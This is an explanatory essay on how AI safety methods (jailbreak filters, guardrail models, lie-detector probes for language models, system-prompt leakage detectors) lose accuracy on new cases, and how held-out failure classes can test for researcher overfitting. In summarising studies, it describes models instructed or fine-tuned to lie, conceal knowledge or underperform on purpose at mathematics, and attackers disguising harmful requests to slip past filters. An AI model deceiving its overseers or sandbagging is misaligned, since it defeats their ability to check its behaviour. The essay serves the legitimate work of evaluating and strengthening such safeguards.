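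A good explanation from its designers is not enough reason to prefer the second filter, though. The first team could say that its six patches all "detect disguise". If the filter then missed the table requests, the team could say that a table is a format and not a disguise. An explanation becomes a prediction only when it commits the team to results that could turn out otherwise. The second team might also be wrong about its own filter. Its language model is instructed to judge purposes but may still be reacting to familiar words.

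Another reason for caution, according to Peter Lipton, is that scientists are poor judges of whether an adjustment to their theory fits naturally with the rest of it. The person who proposed the adjustment may find it coherent when colleagues can see that it is a fudge. For example, the phlogiston theory held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When defenders of the theory learned that some things gain weight when they burn, they proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

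An adjustment made after the fact can still prove justified. When the discovery of argon seemed to threaten Mendeleev's periodic table, chemists added a column for it. Douglas and Magnus observe that this would have looked like a mere attempt to rescue the table if it had not quickly led to successful predictions of neon and other gases. They contrast this with Bode's law, a formula for the sizes of planetary orbits, which correctly predicted the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt but had no known mechanism. Neptune was then found far from the predicted distance. A couple of successful predictions are therefore weaker evidence for a rule that nobody can explain than for one that follows from a tested mechanism.

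### Discarding failures or adjusting them

Alignment researchers have debated a related problem using a numerical example. Suppose a company has 1,000 ideas for training an AI model, and 10% of them would produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intend. The company also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

If the company trains a model on each idea and discards every model that fails, 90 of the 100 aligned models remain, along with 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

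Suppose the company instead adjusts each failing model until it passes, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned. Then nearly all 1,000 models pass but only about 100 are aligned, so the probability that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. The test is the same as before, but because the company adjusted the models to pass it, it can no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. This outcome is likely but not certain, because the example doesn't specify how training would change the models.

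The example is about training models, so applying it to people who revise a filter is an inference, though it seems to carry over in part. Choosing the best of 20 finished versions resembles discarding failures, although luck still inflates the winner's score. Patching resembles adjusting a failure until it passes. The Kaggle competitions described earlier are loosely consistent with this, since entrants chose between models largely by their scores and the meta-analysis found little overfitting. But real development usually mixes choosing and patching, with the scores of earlier versions guiding what the team tries next.

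The analogy is weakest when engineers learn from a failure. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 filters are general and 900 are narrow, and that the 60 requests separate them as well as the company's test separates models. If the engineers discard the filters that fail, 50% of those that pass will again be general. If they instead patch every filter until it passes, but make none of the narrow ones general, only 10% of the passing filters will be general. If reading the failures helps them find and fix the underlying fault in 400 of the narrow filters, 500 of the 1,000 will be general, and patching will do as well as discarding. If they fix more than 400, patching will do better.

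Researchers who defend training on a test make the same point about models, using Bayes' rule in the form

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

Training on the test tends to shrink the last ratio, but it may also raise the odds that a model is aligned before it takes the test. If the company discards failures instead, it starts from odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by 9, which gives even odds. If training on the test makes every model pass, the ratio falls to 1, so the company does better than by discarding failures only if the training makes more than half of its models aligned. However, only 18% of models in the example pass without training on the test, so a company that discards failures would train between five and six models on average to get one that passes, and it may be unable to afford more than one or two.

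Discarding also works less well if the ideas tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the company's ideas work and a 50% chance that none do, so the average is still 10%. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first nine fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has only about a 21% chance, because nine failures suggest that none of the company's ideas work.

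The case for discarding also depends on a good test and a fair number of good ideas, as its proponents concede. If only 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned, even if nobody has adjusted a model to pass the test.

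## How much do safety methods lose on new cases?

Published losses range from almost nothing to nearly all of a method's apparent skill. In one test of guardrail models, the top performer's accuracy fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on new ones, while another model's fell by only 6.5 points. Some lie detectors work almost as well on a new kind of lie, but others then rate honest answers as more suspicious than lies. Few of these figures measure researcher overfitting alone, because scores can fall on new cases for other reasons.

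### Three explanations of a drop

Suppose the filter team tries its filter on requests laid out as tables with blank cells, and the share it blocks falls from 95% to 40%. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Narrow training data.** The language model inside the filter learned from plenty of role-play and very few tables.
- **Harder cases.** Harm is more difficult to recognise in a table, so any filter would do worse.
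- **The researcher's tuning.** The team fitted its rules to the 60 requests it had read.

These explanations make different predictions. If the training data were too narrow, training the model on some table requests should restore its score on new ones. If tables are harder, a filter that nobody tuned on the 60 requests should lose about as much. If the team's tuning caused the loss, the loss should have grown as the team revised the filter. For example, the revisions might have raised the share of requests blocked from 70% to 95% for the familiar kinds, but only from 38% to 40% for tables.

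More than one explanation can be true, and they can overlap. For example, a researcher who picks training data by watching a development score is tuning, even if the result looks like it was caused by narrow training data.

### Ten guardrail models and 145 new prompts

*SoK*, a review of the field by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), found that developers often tailor guardrails to particular attacks and judge them mainly on particular benchmarks. This gave reason to expect large losses on new cases. For example, one early design blocks statistically improbable text. It catches GCG, the automated attack described earlier, because GCG adds unreadable strings to a request, but it doesn't catch a harmful request in ordinary prose.

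*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a professional setting, such as a company's security test or a research project. Accuracy was the share of prompts for which a model correctly blocked a harmful request or allowed a harmless one. All nine models with separate figures for the two groups were less accurate on the new prompts. Accuracy fell most for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B (57.2 percentage points) and least for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (6.5 percentage points).

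The two groups contain very different shares of harmless prompts, which distorts the comparison. About 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are harmless, but only ten of the 145 new ones are. A guardrail that allowed everything would score about 38% on the published prompts and 7% on the new ones, so it would appear to lose 31 points even though its ability hadn't changed. Young doesn't give separate scores for harmful prompts in each group, but the published totals are enough to estimate them.

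| Model | All prompts: published | All prompts: new | Harmful only: published (estimate) | Harmful only: new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

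The estimates are ranges because the paper doesn't report each model's results on the ten harmless new prompts. Under these estimates, Qwen3Guard's loss barely changes, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported loss of 26 points nearly disappears. LlamaGuard-3-8B missed most harmful prompts in both groups, and its score was higher on the published prompts only because so many of them were harmless.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B shows no clear loss on harmful prompts either. Young suggests that it may suit settings where people expect new attacks, and it caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard. However, it got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong, compared with about 9% for Qwen3Guard. A small generalisation gap alone is weak evidence that a guardrail is good, since one that guessed at random would have no gap.

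The five sources in the paper's table of prompts add up to 1,545, but the paper gives the total as 1,445. The difference is in the harmless prompts, which add up to 610, though the table lists their total as 510. The reported accuracies fit 510, so the estimates above use that number.

The loss of 57 points is too large to be due to chance, even with only 145 new prompts, since Young puts the margin of error for that group at 8.2 points. But this margin doesn't account for how the prompts were chosen. Young is the paper's only author and acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Two styles, business and research settings, make up 75 of the 145. The ten models together got 96.8% of the business prompts wrong, so someone who wrote fewer of those might have found a much smaller loss.

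The new prompts are probably also harder than the published ones. Young's explanation for the gap is that the published prompts tend to ask for harm openly, while the new ones hide it in a plausible context. A few of the new prompts may not deserve blocking, since one of the printed examples reads like a routine question about security. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, which shows that they applied one policy consistently, but Alibaba may have trained its model to enforce a different one.

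Publication alone doesn't seem to make prompts easy. The ten models' combined error rate was between 9% and 28% on categories from JailbreakBench, a standard public benchmark, but 57% on jailbreaks people used in 2022 and 2023.

Young also ran five of the models with seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, which Young takes as a sign that it had learned general concepts of safety. Yet the same model had the largest loss on new prompts, so a method that is stable across instruction templates can still fail on new requests.

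The study therefore shows that a strong guardrail can miss most of a new group of harmful requests, but it doesn't show why. Young says the gap could come from memorised benchmark prompts, overfitting to their style, a shift in the kind of prompt or real differences in ability. The paper has no record of how often each developer revised its model after seeing benchmark scores. A third group of prompts, newly written but as openly harmful as the published ones, would help explain the gap. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of those, the disguise in the other new prompts would explain most of its loss.

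### Lie detectors on new kinds of lie

Research on lie detectors is more informative, because different groups have tested the same methods on several kinds of lie and sometimes retrained the detectors. Here, a language model lies if it states something it believes is false.

Early results were encouraging. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a detector that follows a suspected lie with a fixed list of questions unrelated to it and classifies the model's answers. They trained it only on GPT-3.5 instructed to lie about facts, but it also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie and in new contexts, and they called it "remarkably general".

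Another common detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. To train one, researchers often show the model the same factual statement twice, instructing it once to be honest and once to be dishonest.

Kretschmar and colleagues tested both approaches in 2025 with Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets. The datasets differ in what the model lies about and why. In some, the prompt encourages the lie. In another, researchers have fine-tuned the model to conceal that it knows the user's gender. In the hardest, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it answers correctly elsewhere. In many settings the earlier detectors had a balanced accuracy near 50%, which is chance. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers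 it lets through.)

Results for individual datasets are more varied. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists the benchmark's scores for one probe on Llama-3.3-70B. The scores are AUROCs, the probability that a random lie gets a more suspicious score than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 1.00 on a game in which the model tries to convince someone of a falsehood, 0.95 on lies told under instruction and 0.93 on concealed insider trading, so it transferred very well from simple facts to some quite different lies. But it scored only 0.45 on the hidden gender and 0.12 on denials of hazardous knowledge, where it usually rated honest answers as more suspicious than lies.

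A detector can also rank lies well and still catch none of them. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way at a different layer of the model, and AUROC on the denials rose from 0.12 to 0.936. But the new probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. A detector that flags nothing has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Adjusting the threshold for each dataset changed balanced accuracy by a few hundredths at most.

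Even the 0.936 partly reflects wording. Nearly all the lies in that dataset deny knowing an answer, while most of the honest replies don't. Checking only whether a reply contains a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only lies and honest denials with identical wording, the probe scored 0.779.

### Trained liars

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ran the broadest of these tests. They first instructed 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. They then fine-tuned models to conceal something, such as a habit of inventing citations or doing badly at mathematics on purpose. This produced 13 models trained to lie. The table gives median scores for three detectors: the usual probe, the unrelated-questions method and a probe applied as the model answers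 "did you lie?".

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: instructed lies | Balanced accuracy: trained liars | AUROC: instructed lies | AUROC: trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The fourth detector, a language model that reads the suspect model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. It had an advantage there because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the reasoning showed that the model believed otherwise. The other detectors had an advantage on the instructed lies, because the researchers chose those detectors' settings using other instructed lies.

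In a follow-up experiment that helps to explain the losses, Cooney and colleagues instructed ordinary models to hide the user's gender, without fine-tuning them. The usual probe and the unrelated-questions method performed near chance, so this kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its loss on the trained liars. The experiment covers only one of the hidden behaviours, but few other studies vary the kind of lie separately from how researchers produced it.

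Cooney and colleagues also found reasons to distrust some earlier scores. One probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Correcting a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold reduced the detection rate to 73.2%. A measurement error can therefore inflate a score as much as overfitting can.

Errors in the test data can also make a detector look worse than it is. A model fine-tuned to say something false may have come to believe it, or may be repeating a phrase without believing otherwise. A detector that classifies its answer as honest would then be correct, but the benchmark would record a miss. One earlier model, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed in 23% of new situations that the user was male. Cooney and colleagues also found unreliable labels in the part of Liars' Bench where models lie under pressure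 from a harmful request, so some of the reported failures may be due to wrong labels rather than the detectors.

### Narrow training data or harder lies

If a detector fails on a new kind of lie, researchers can train another one on that kind and see whether it succeeds. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) did this in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, using four of the benchmark's datasets and one model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Six types of probe trained on other data had average AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.48. A probe trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93.

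*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on ten datasets with the smaller Gemma 2 9B. A generic probe averaged 0.689, while probes trained on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

These results are good evidence that narrow training data explain much of the loss, because the retrained probes could separate the new lies from honest answers. Wrong multiple-choice answers given in a harmful context were somewhat harder to detect even with retraining, and the probe that Moustafa and colleagues trained on them scored only 0.75 to 0.82. Their low average for transferred probes also slightly understates how well probes transfer, because they left out the insider trading and the lies told under instruction, on which an earlier probe had done well with Llama.

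But a retrained probe can score well by learning a shortcut. If nearly every lie in a dataset is a denial, the probe can learn to spot denials, and a near-perfect score is then no evidence that it detects lying.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half given as an ordinary assistant and half while playing one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This is debatable, since an actor isn't usually lying, but a user who believes the answer is misled either way.

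The researchers tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. On Llama, most had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But a probe could succeed in that test by recognising the character's prompt. The researchers then put the true and false answers after the same character prompt. The "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and a probe trained with honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Another probe hardly changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. Its developers had trained it on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt, so it could not have learned to rely on the prompt.

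The stable probe failed another test, in which von Klinski and colleagues made the correct answer break a formatting instruction and the incorrect answer follow it. The probe scored 0.032, so it almost always rated the incorrect answer as more truthful. Every other earlier probe also scored below chance, except one that tended to rate incorrect answers as more truthful in the other tests.

The researchers then trained their own probe on simple factual statements, as an earlier probe had been, and added questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. The earlier probe had scored 0.885 when all answers shared a character prompt and 0.105 on the formatting test. The new probe scored 0.976 and 1.000, respectively. Because both probes are simple linear classifiers, this is the clearest evidence in these studies that better training data can prevent a loss.

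The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers designed the training data to remove the shortcuts they had already identified, and there are probably others. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three of their tests for specific shortcuts but scored 0.171 on the role-played answers. The researchers could not fully explain why.

### Whether one detector can cover every lie

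Natarajan and colleagues conclude from the uneven results that nobody should expect a universal deception probe. They think an organisation should decide which kind of deception worries it most and train a probe for that. To test this, they wrote 57 pairs of instructions and used them to train probes. Some of the pairs targeted a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The single probe that did best on a small validation set averaged 0.721, only slightly above the generic probe's 0.689. When they picked the best specialised probe for each dataset in hindsight, the average rose to 0.797.

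The 0.797 is inflated because the researchers chose the winning probes on the same answers they used to score them. To check how much of this was luck, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with the roughly 6% expected if all 16 specialised probes were equally good. They also generated new examples of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the generic one on 12 kinds, but was among the best three on only eight. Choosing a probe for a particular threat therefore seems to help, though the labels for kinds of deception are only a rough guide to which probe will work.

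This is weaker evidence that a general detector is impossible, because all 57 pairs of instructions accompanied the same sort of simple factual statement. A probe trained on more varied lies might do better, and Al Zami and colleagues found some support for this. On Llama, their ordinary probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset their training data came from and 0.732 on the others. When they trained probes on five datasets and tested them on the sixth, the average was 0.850. The more varied training data recovered almost half of the loss, though a deployed detector would still face lies unlike any in the six datasets.

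### Looking for the effect of tuning

Retraining experiments reveal little about how much a researcher's own revisions contribute. Al Zami and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because they designed their detector after seeing an earlier one fail on the dataset of denials of hazardous knowledge. They write that this dataset "served as development data rather than as a blind test".

Their detector combines two measurements of internal activity, one based on honest and deceptive role-play and the other on questions the model can and cannot answer. On five Liars' Bench datasets it averaged 0.906, about 13 points above a plain probe's 0.778. The researchers then stopped adjusting their procedure and tested it on eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, where it scored 0.657, about 13 points below the plain probe's 0.784.

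If the competition's lies had simply been harder, the plain probe should have lost accuracy too. The reversal is what one would expect if the researchers had fitted the new detector to the benchmark. But some of the new detector's loss in the competition may come from the change of model, because the competition used different models and the detector depends heavily on the model. On fresh lies from Llama, the model the researchers had used for most of their development, the new detector scored 0.960 and the plain probe 0.971. On fresh lies from Gemma, the new detector scored 0.625 and the plain probe 0.932.

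The researchers had also added ten new role-play characters in response to the failure. These raised the role-play measurement's average by 0.101 on Llama. The researchers then compared this gain with the effect of adding randomly chosen characters, and about one in six random additions helped as much. The repair may have been a good idea, but a lucky choice of characters could also explain the gain.

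To measure the effect of tuning directly, a team would need to keep every version of a method and score each one on old and new cases, without changing the training data. It could also tune one copy of the method on a single benchmark and another on several, then compare how much performance each loses on cases outside those benchmarks.

### Why image classifiers and Kaggle entries lost less

Large-scale comparisons of this kind in ordinary machine learning have turned out better than many had feared. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built the new image tests described earlier, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell on the new tests, but models that did better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones too, and their lead was slightly larger. If years of tuning on the old tests had caused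 the drops, recent gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new images.

The Kaggle study by Roelofs and colleagues, published the same year, found little overfitting. Later work on tuning to test sets has mostly supported this reassuring view.

The ranking of models mostly held on the new images, but it changed in Young's test of guardrails. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy of nine models on the published prompts and the fifth highest on the new ones. Two of the models that overtook it blocked or mishandled many harmless prompts, so their lead partly reflects a greater tendency to block prompts of any kind. But WildGuard also overtook it, with almost the same accuracy on harmless prompts. A company that chose a guardrail by its benchmark rank could have picked the wrong one for the new prompts.

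Safety tests differ from the image and Kaggle tests in several ways that make losses more likely, one of which is that they are smaller. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so at 75% accuracy the standard error is about 0.2 points. Picking the best of 20 equally good models would inflate the score by less than half a point, compared with 11 points in the filter team's case.

The new cases in those studies also resembled the old ones. Kaggle normally splits one collection of data into public and private parts, and Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the original image collections. Even on their careful copy of ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11–14%. Guardrails and lie detectors often face kinds of requests or lies that nobody collected during development, so the image results give no reason to expect a smaller loss for these methods.

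Unlike photographs, harmful requests also change in response to a classifier, because the people making them adapt. If a filter has a 95% chance of blocking each attempt, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better, as outsiders do when they attack published defences.

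## What does a held-out failure class test, and how is one built?

A held-out failure class is a whole kind of failure that had no influence on a method's development. It can test whether the method works on kinds of failure nobody prepared it for, which a random sample of held-out cases can't do.

Suppose the filter team had held out 12 of its 60 requests at random before starting work. The chance that all ten requests of any one kind would be among those 12 is about one in 200 million. In practice, the team would see examples of every kind while developing the filter, and the held-out requests would only test it on more examples of those kinds.

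Now suppose the finished filter blocks 95% of requests of the six known kinds but only 30% of others, and that 40% of the harmful requests people send are of other kinds. In use, the filter blocks

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30% = 69%.

A random sample of held-out requests from the six kinds still gives a score of about 95%. If the team had kept one whole kind, such as the requests in cipher, out of development, the score for that kind would probably have been much closer to 30%.

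Even the 69% depends on how people behave. If people whose requests are blocked switch to other kinds of request, and those kinds rise from 40% to 80% of all requests, the filter will block only 43%.

### Building the set

The team first has to sort its known failures into classes by cause rather than by wording. A request in the past tense and a request about a hypothetical future look different, but the filter might miss both because its instructions describe only people who want help now. One new sentence in the instructions would fix both, so if the team developed the filter on the past-tense requests and held out the hypothetical ones, it would pass easily.

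One label can also cover failures with different causes. The filter may miss some requests buried in documents because it reads only the first 2,000 words, and others because it treats everything in a document as text to summarise. These failures belong in separate classes, since a fix for one wouldn't help with the other.

Causes are harder to see than wording. Someone has to read the failures and test explanations, for example by moving a buried request to the top of its document and checking whether the filter then catches it. Whoever does this learns a lot about the failures, so a different person should revise the filter. The causes also depend on the version of the filter. A filter built on a newer language model might read the cipher easily, and the cipher requests would then no longer share a cause of failure.

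The team then sets some classes aside before development starts, preferably at random. If it waited until the filter was half finished, it would already have a sense of which classes the filter handles well.

Nobody who revises the filter, chooses the judge or decides when to stop should see the held-out classes or receive scores on them. A colleague who has seen the held-out set could leak information unintentionally by remarking that the filter ought to do something about tables. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar danger in training AI models. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) Developers can accidentally put pressure on properties of a model that they meant to hold out, and their evaluations can then mislead them badly.

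When development is over, the team runs the final version once and reports each class separately. If the filter blocks 96%, 94%, 93%, 91% and 12% of five held-out classes, it works well on four and poorly on the fifth. Reporting only the 77% average would make the filter look mediocre overall and hide the specific weakness that attackers will look for.

The team should fix the hole before release. The fifth class then becomes a development class, so the team needs another unseen class to support a general claim about the repaired filter. The team can still publish the frozen version's scores, as long as it makes clear that the released version is different.

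Testing once is harder than it sounds, because servers crash and scoring scripts have bugs. In 2024 METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published example guidelines that address this. An evaluator improves an AI agent on a development suite of tasks, then runs it on a separate test suite and sorts the failures into three types:

- **Spurious failures** have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. For example, a bug may cut off the agent's instructions. The evaluator fixes these even during the test.
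- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as poor reasoning about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the development suite but leaves any that appear in the test.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for one task that might do harm on others, such as extra code for reading one awkward website. The evaluator can either patch these during the test as well, or work on them only in development and let the rest count as failures.

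A filter crash before it reads a request would be a spurious failure. A miss on a table request would be closer to a tradeoff, since a rule for tables is easy to write but may not help with other formats. A team that adds the rule during the test and counts the request as blocked has gone back to developing the filter.

METR's guidelines for measuring dangerous capabilities forbid choosing which runs to exclude or repeat in a way that lowers the score, because the worry is that an evaluator will make a model look weaker than it is. Someone evaluating a safety method is tempted to make the method look better than it is, so the rule there should forbid choices that raise the score.

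In its guidelines, METR also treats a development score well above the test score as a possible sign of overfitting, especially if the two suites produce different kinds of failure. In that case it recommends running a less tuned version of the agent to see whether the tuning has lowered the test score. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Its rule also requires only that the development and test tasks be different, so a team could follow it and still test only on the kinds of task it had developed for.

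### Deciding what counts as a different class

Developers have a lot of freedom in how they define classes. They could develop a filter on role-play requests involving a retired chemist, hold out those involving a retired pharmacist, and accurately describe the result as performance on an unseen class. Few teams would be this blatant, but any team could make a milder version of this mistake without noticing, because two classes with different names may share the features the filter reacts to.

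*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) is a recent example of how hard this is to judge from outside. It presents AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its standing instructions. The researchers trained the detector on three of four families of attack, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each family had been held out. Each round used about 8,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, half of them attacks. AdvGuard caught every attack in three of the families and 99.9% in the other, with no false alarms.

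The result could mean that AdvGuard detects something common to all attempts to extract a chatbot's instructions, or that the four families are near-duplicates. The families are named after the tools or papers that produced them, and separate tools can generate similar text, especially when they are built for the same purpose.

A crude baseline would help decide between them. If a list of suspicious phrases taken from three of the families also caught nearly everything in the fourth, the test would be too easy to provide much evidence about AdvGuard. A similar check in the lie-detector research described earlier showed that looking for denials did almost as well as a probe.

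The filter team could make a similar check before development. It would write a narrow rule for one class, such as a list of phrases common in its role-play requests, and see whether the rule also catches requests in the class it plans to hold out. If it does, the two classes are too similar. The rule has to be narrow because a general improvement to the filter should help with every class, however different they are.

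Rotating through the classes, as the AdvGuard researchers did, makes good use of a small collection. Each class is kept out of the detector's training data in turn, but all four still influence the design if the researchers studied them beforehand or revised the detector after seeing each round's results. Rotation is therefore a good test for narrow training data but a weaker one for researcher overfitting. Testing for researcher overfitting requires withholding a class from the researchers as well as from the model.

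Boundaries between datasets matter too, not just those between classes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers for malicious prompts in two ways, by leaving out a whole category of attack and by leaving out a whole dataset. Leaving out a dataset is standard in research on how well models transfer to new settings, but according to the paper, nobody had adopted it for classifying prompt attacks.

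The two methods detect different shortcuts. A dataset often has its own style, because the same few people wrote it or the same program formatted it. Leaving out a category keeps other attacks from the same dataset in training, so a classifier can still use that style. Leaving out a dataset removes its style from training but may keep attacks of the same category from other datasets. If one engineer on the filter team wrote all 60 requests, the filter may have adapted to her way of writing, and testing it on a seventh class that she also wrote would not reveal this. The strictest test would use a new kind of request from a new author.

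Someone other than the developers should therefore decide whether a class is different enough. If nobody else is available, the team can at least use a criterion it doesn't control, such as holding out every technique first published after a certain date. A date cutoff is imperfect, though, because many new techniques are old ones with a small change.

### How many classes are enough

Suppose the team holds out ten classes, counts a class as failing if the filter blocks less than 80% of it, and finds that none of the ten fails. If a share *p* of all classes were failing and the team had drawn its ten at random, the chance of finding no failing class would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 26%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the team can't rule out that its filter fails on a quarter of all classes.

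With *m* held-out classes and no failures, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*):

| Held-out classes, none failing | 95% upper bound on the share of failing classes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Few safety teams could assemble 59 separate classes, and AdvGuard's four perfect or nearly perfect results are compatible with failure on half of all attack families. Even one failure among the ten classes raises the bound from 26% to 39%.

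Adding requests to a class barely helps beyond 30. A filter that blocks 40% of such requests would almost never block 24 or more out of 30, so 30 are enough to identify most bad failures. Ten classes of 30 requests provide far more evidence about new classes than one class of 300, but finding ten kinds of request is much more work than writing 300 of one kind. Near-duplicate classes also reduce the effective number of classes without anyone noticing. If the team's ten classes have only four distinct causes, the bound is 53%.

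The bound is also on the share of classes, not the share of requests. A filter that fails on only one class in a hundred could still let most harmful requests through if attackers came to favor that class because it works.

All this assumes that the held-out classes are a random sample of the classes the filter will encounter, which is rarely true. A team can hold out only classes that somebody has already thought of, and those are likely to be the obvious ones. The held-out classes therefore exclude the attacks that people will invent next year, knowing which of this year's no longer work.

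Choosing the held-out classes at random partly solves the problem. If the team lists 30 known classes, holds out ten at random and finds that the filter fails on none of them, it can say with 95% confidence that the filter fails on no more than six of the 30. That conclusion is sound, but it covers only the listed classes. To extend it to future classes, the team has to argue that they will resemble the listed ones, and that argument depends on how the filter works, not on the sampling.

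A deliberately chosen class is sometimes a better test than a random one. Suppose the team believes its filter recognises harmful purposes whatever the wording, and a critic proposes the class most likely to prove the team wrong. Success on that class may be more convincing than success on several random ones. But the formula no longer applies, and readers have to judge how hard the critic's class was.

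### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set stops being held out once its scores influence the next version. The computer scientist Adam Smith shows how quickly this can happen in his 2017 survey of the mathematics, *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, which describes an analyst working with data whose labels are pure noise. For the filter, the equivalent would be a test set of 1,000 requests that someone has labelled harmful or harmless by tossing a coin, so no filter can have a true accuracy above 50%.

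The analyst submits about 100 arbitrary rules without reading any of the requests, and receives a score for each rule. She keeps the rules that happened to score above 50%, combines them into a filter that follows their majority vote, and submits it. According to Smith, the filter will score about 55%. If she starts with about 1,000 rules, it will score about 67%.

Keeping only the best rule would inflate the score much less. The best of 100 random rules would score about 54% on these 1,000 requests, and the best of 1,000 about 55%. The analyst scores higher because she learns a little about the labels from each score and combines what she learns. The error from picking the best of *k* versions grows roughly with the square root of log *k*, while the error from combining scores can grow with the square root of *k*.

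In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied the same weakness in the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. They designed an attack that overfits using only the public scores, and it made Kaggle's leaderboard rapidly less accurate as the number of submissions grew. However, they found little overfitting in the entries to a real Kaggle competition, so ordinary entrants apparently overfit much less than a determined analyst could.

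The remedies all limit how much each score reveals about the test cases. The simplest is to use fresh cases for every score. The filter team could do this by splitting its 60 requests among 20 versions, with three requests for each. Dwork and colleagues showed that a team can do much better by reusing the same cases and adding a little random noise to each score. The noise hides differences that are due to chance in the sample but leaves larger differences visible. Their method borrows from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Here, it keeps the team from learning much about any one test case.

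Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. An analyst submitting random rules would mostly see the same score, and so couldn't tell which rules to combine.

The table compares how many test cases each approach needs for a reliable answer. It omits constant factors and describes the worst case, in which an analyst exploits the scores as fully as possible.

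| Approach | Cases needed to go from 100 scores to 10,000 | Cases needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Versions all fixed in advance | 2 times as many | 4 times as many |
| Reusing the cases with exact scores | 100 times | 4 times |
| Fresh cases for every score | 200 times | 4 times |
| Adding noise | 10 times | 4 times |
| The Ladder | 2 times | 8 times |

The Ladder appears to handle many submissions with relatively few test cases, but it guarantees only the accuracy of the best score so far, and reducing its error takes many more cases. It is meant for large test sets. For 20 versions and 60 requests, its guarantee (again ignoring constants) allows an error of about 37 points, which is too large to be useful. With 6,000 requests, the allowed error is about 8 points.

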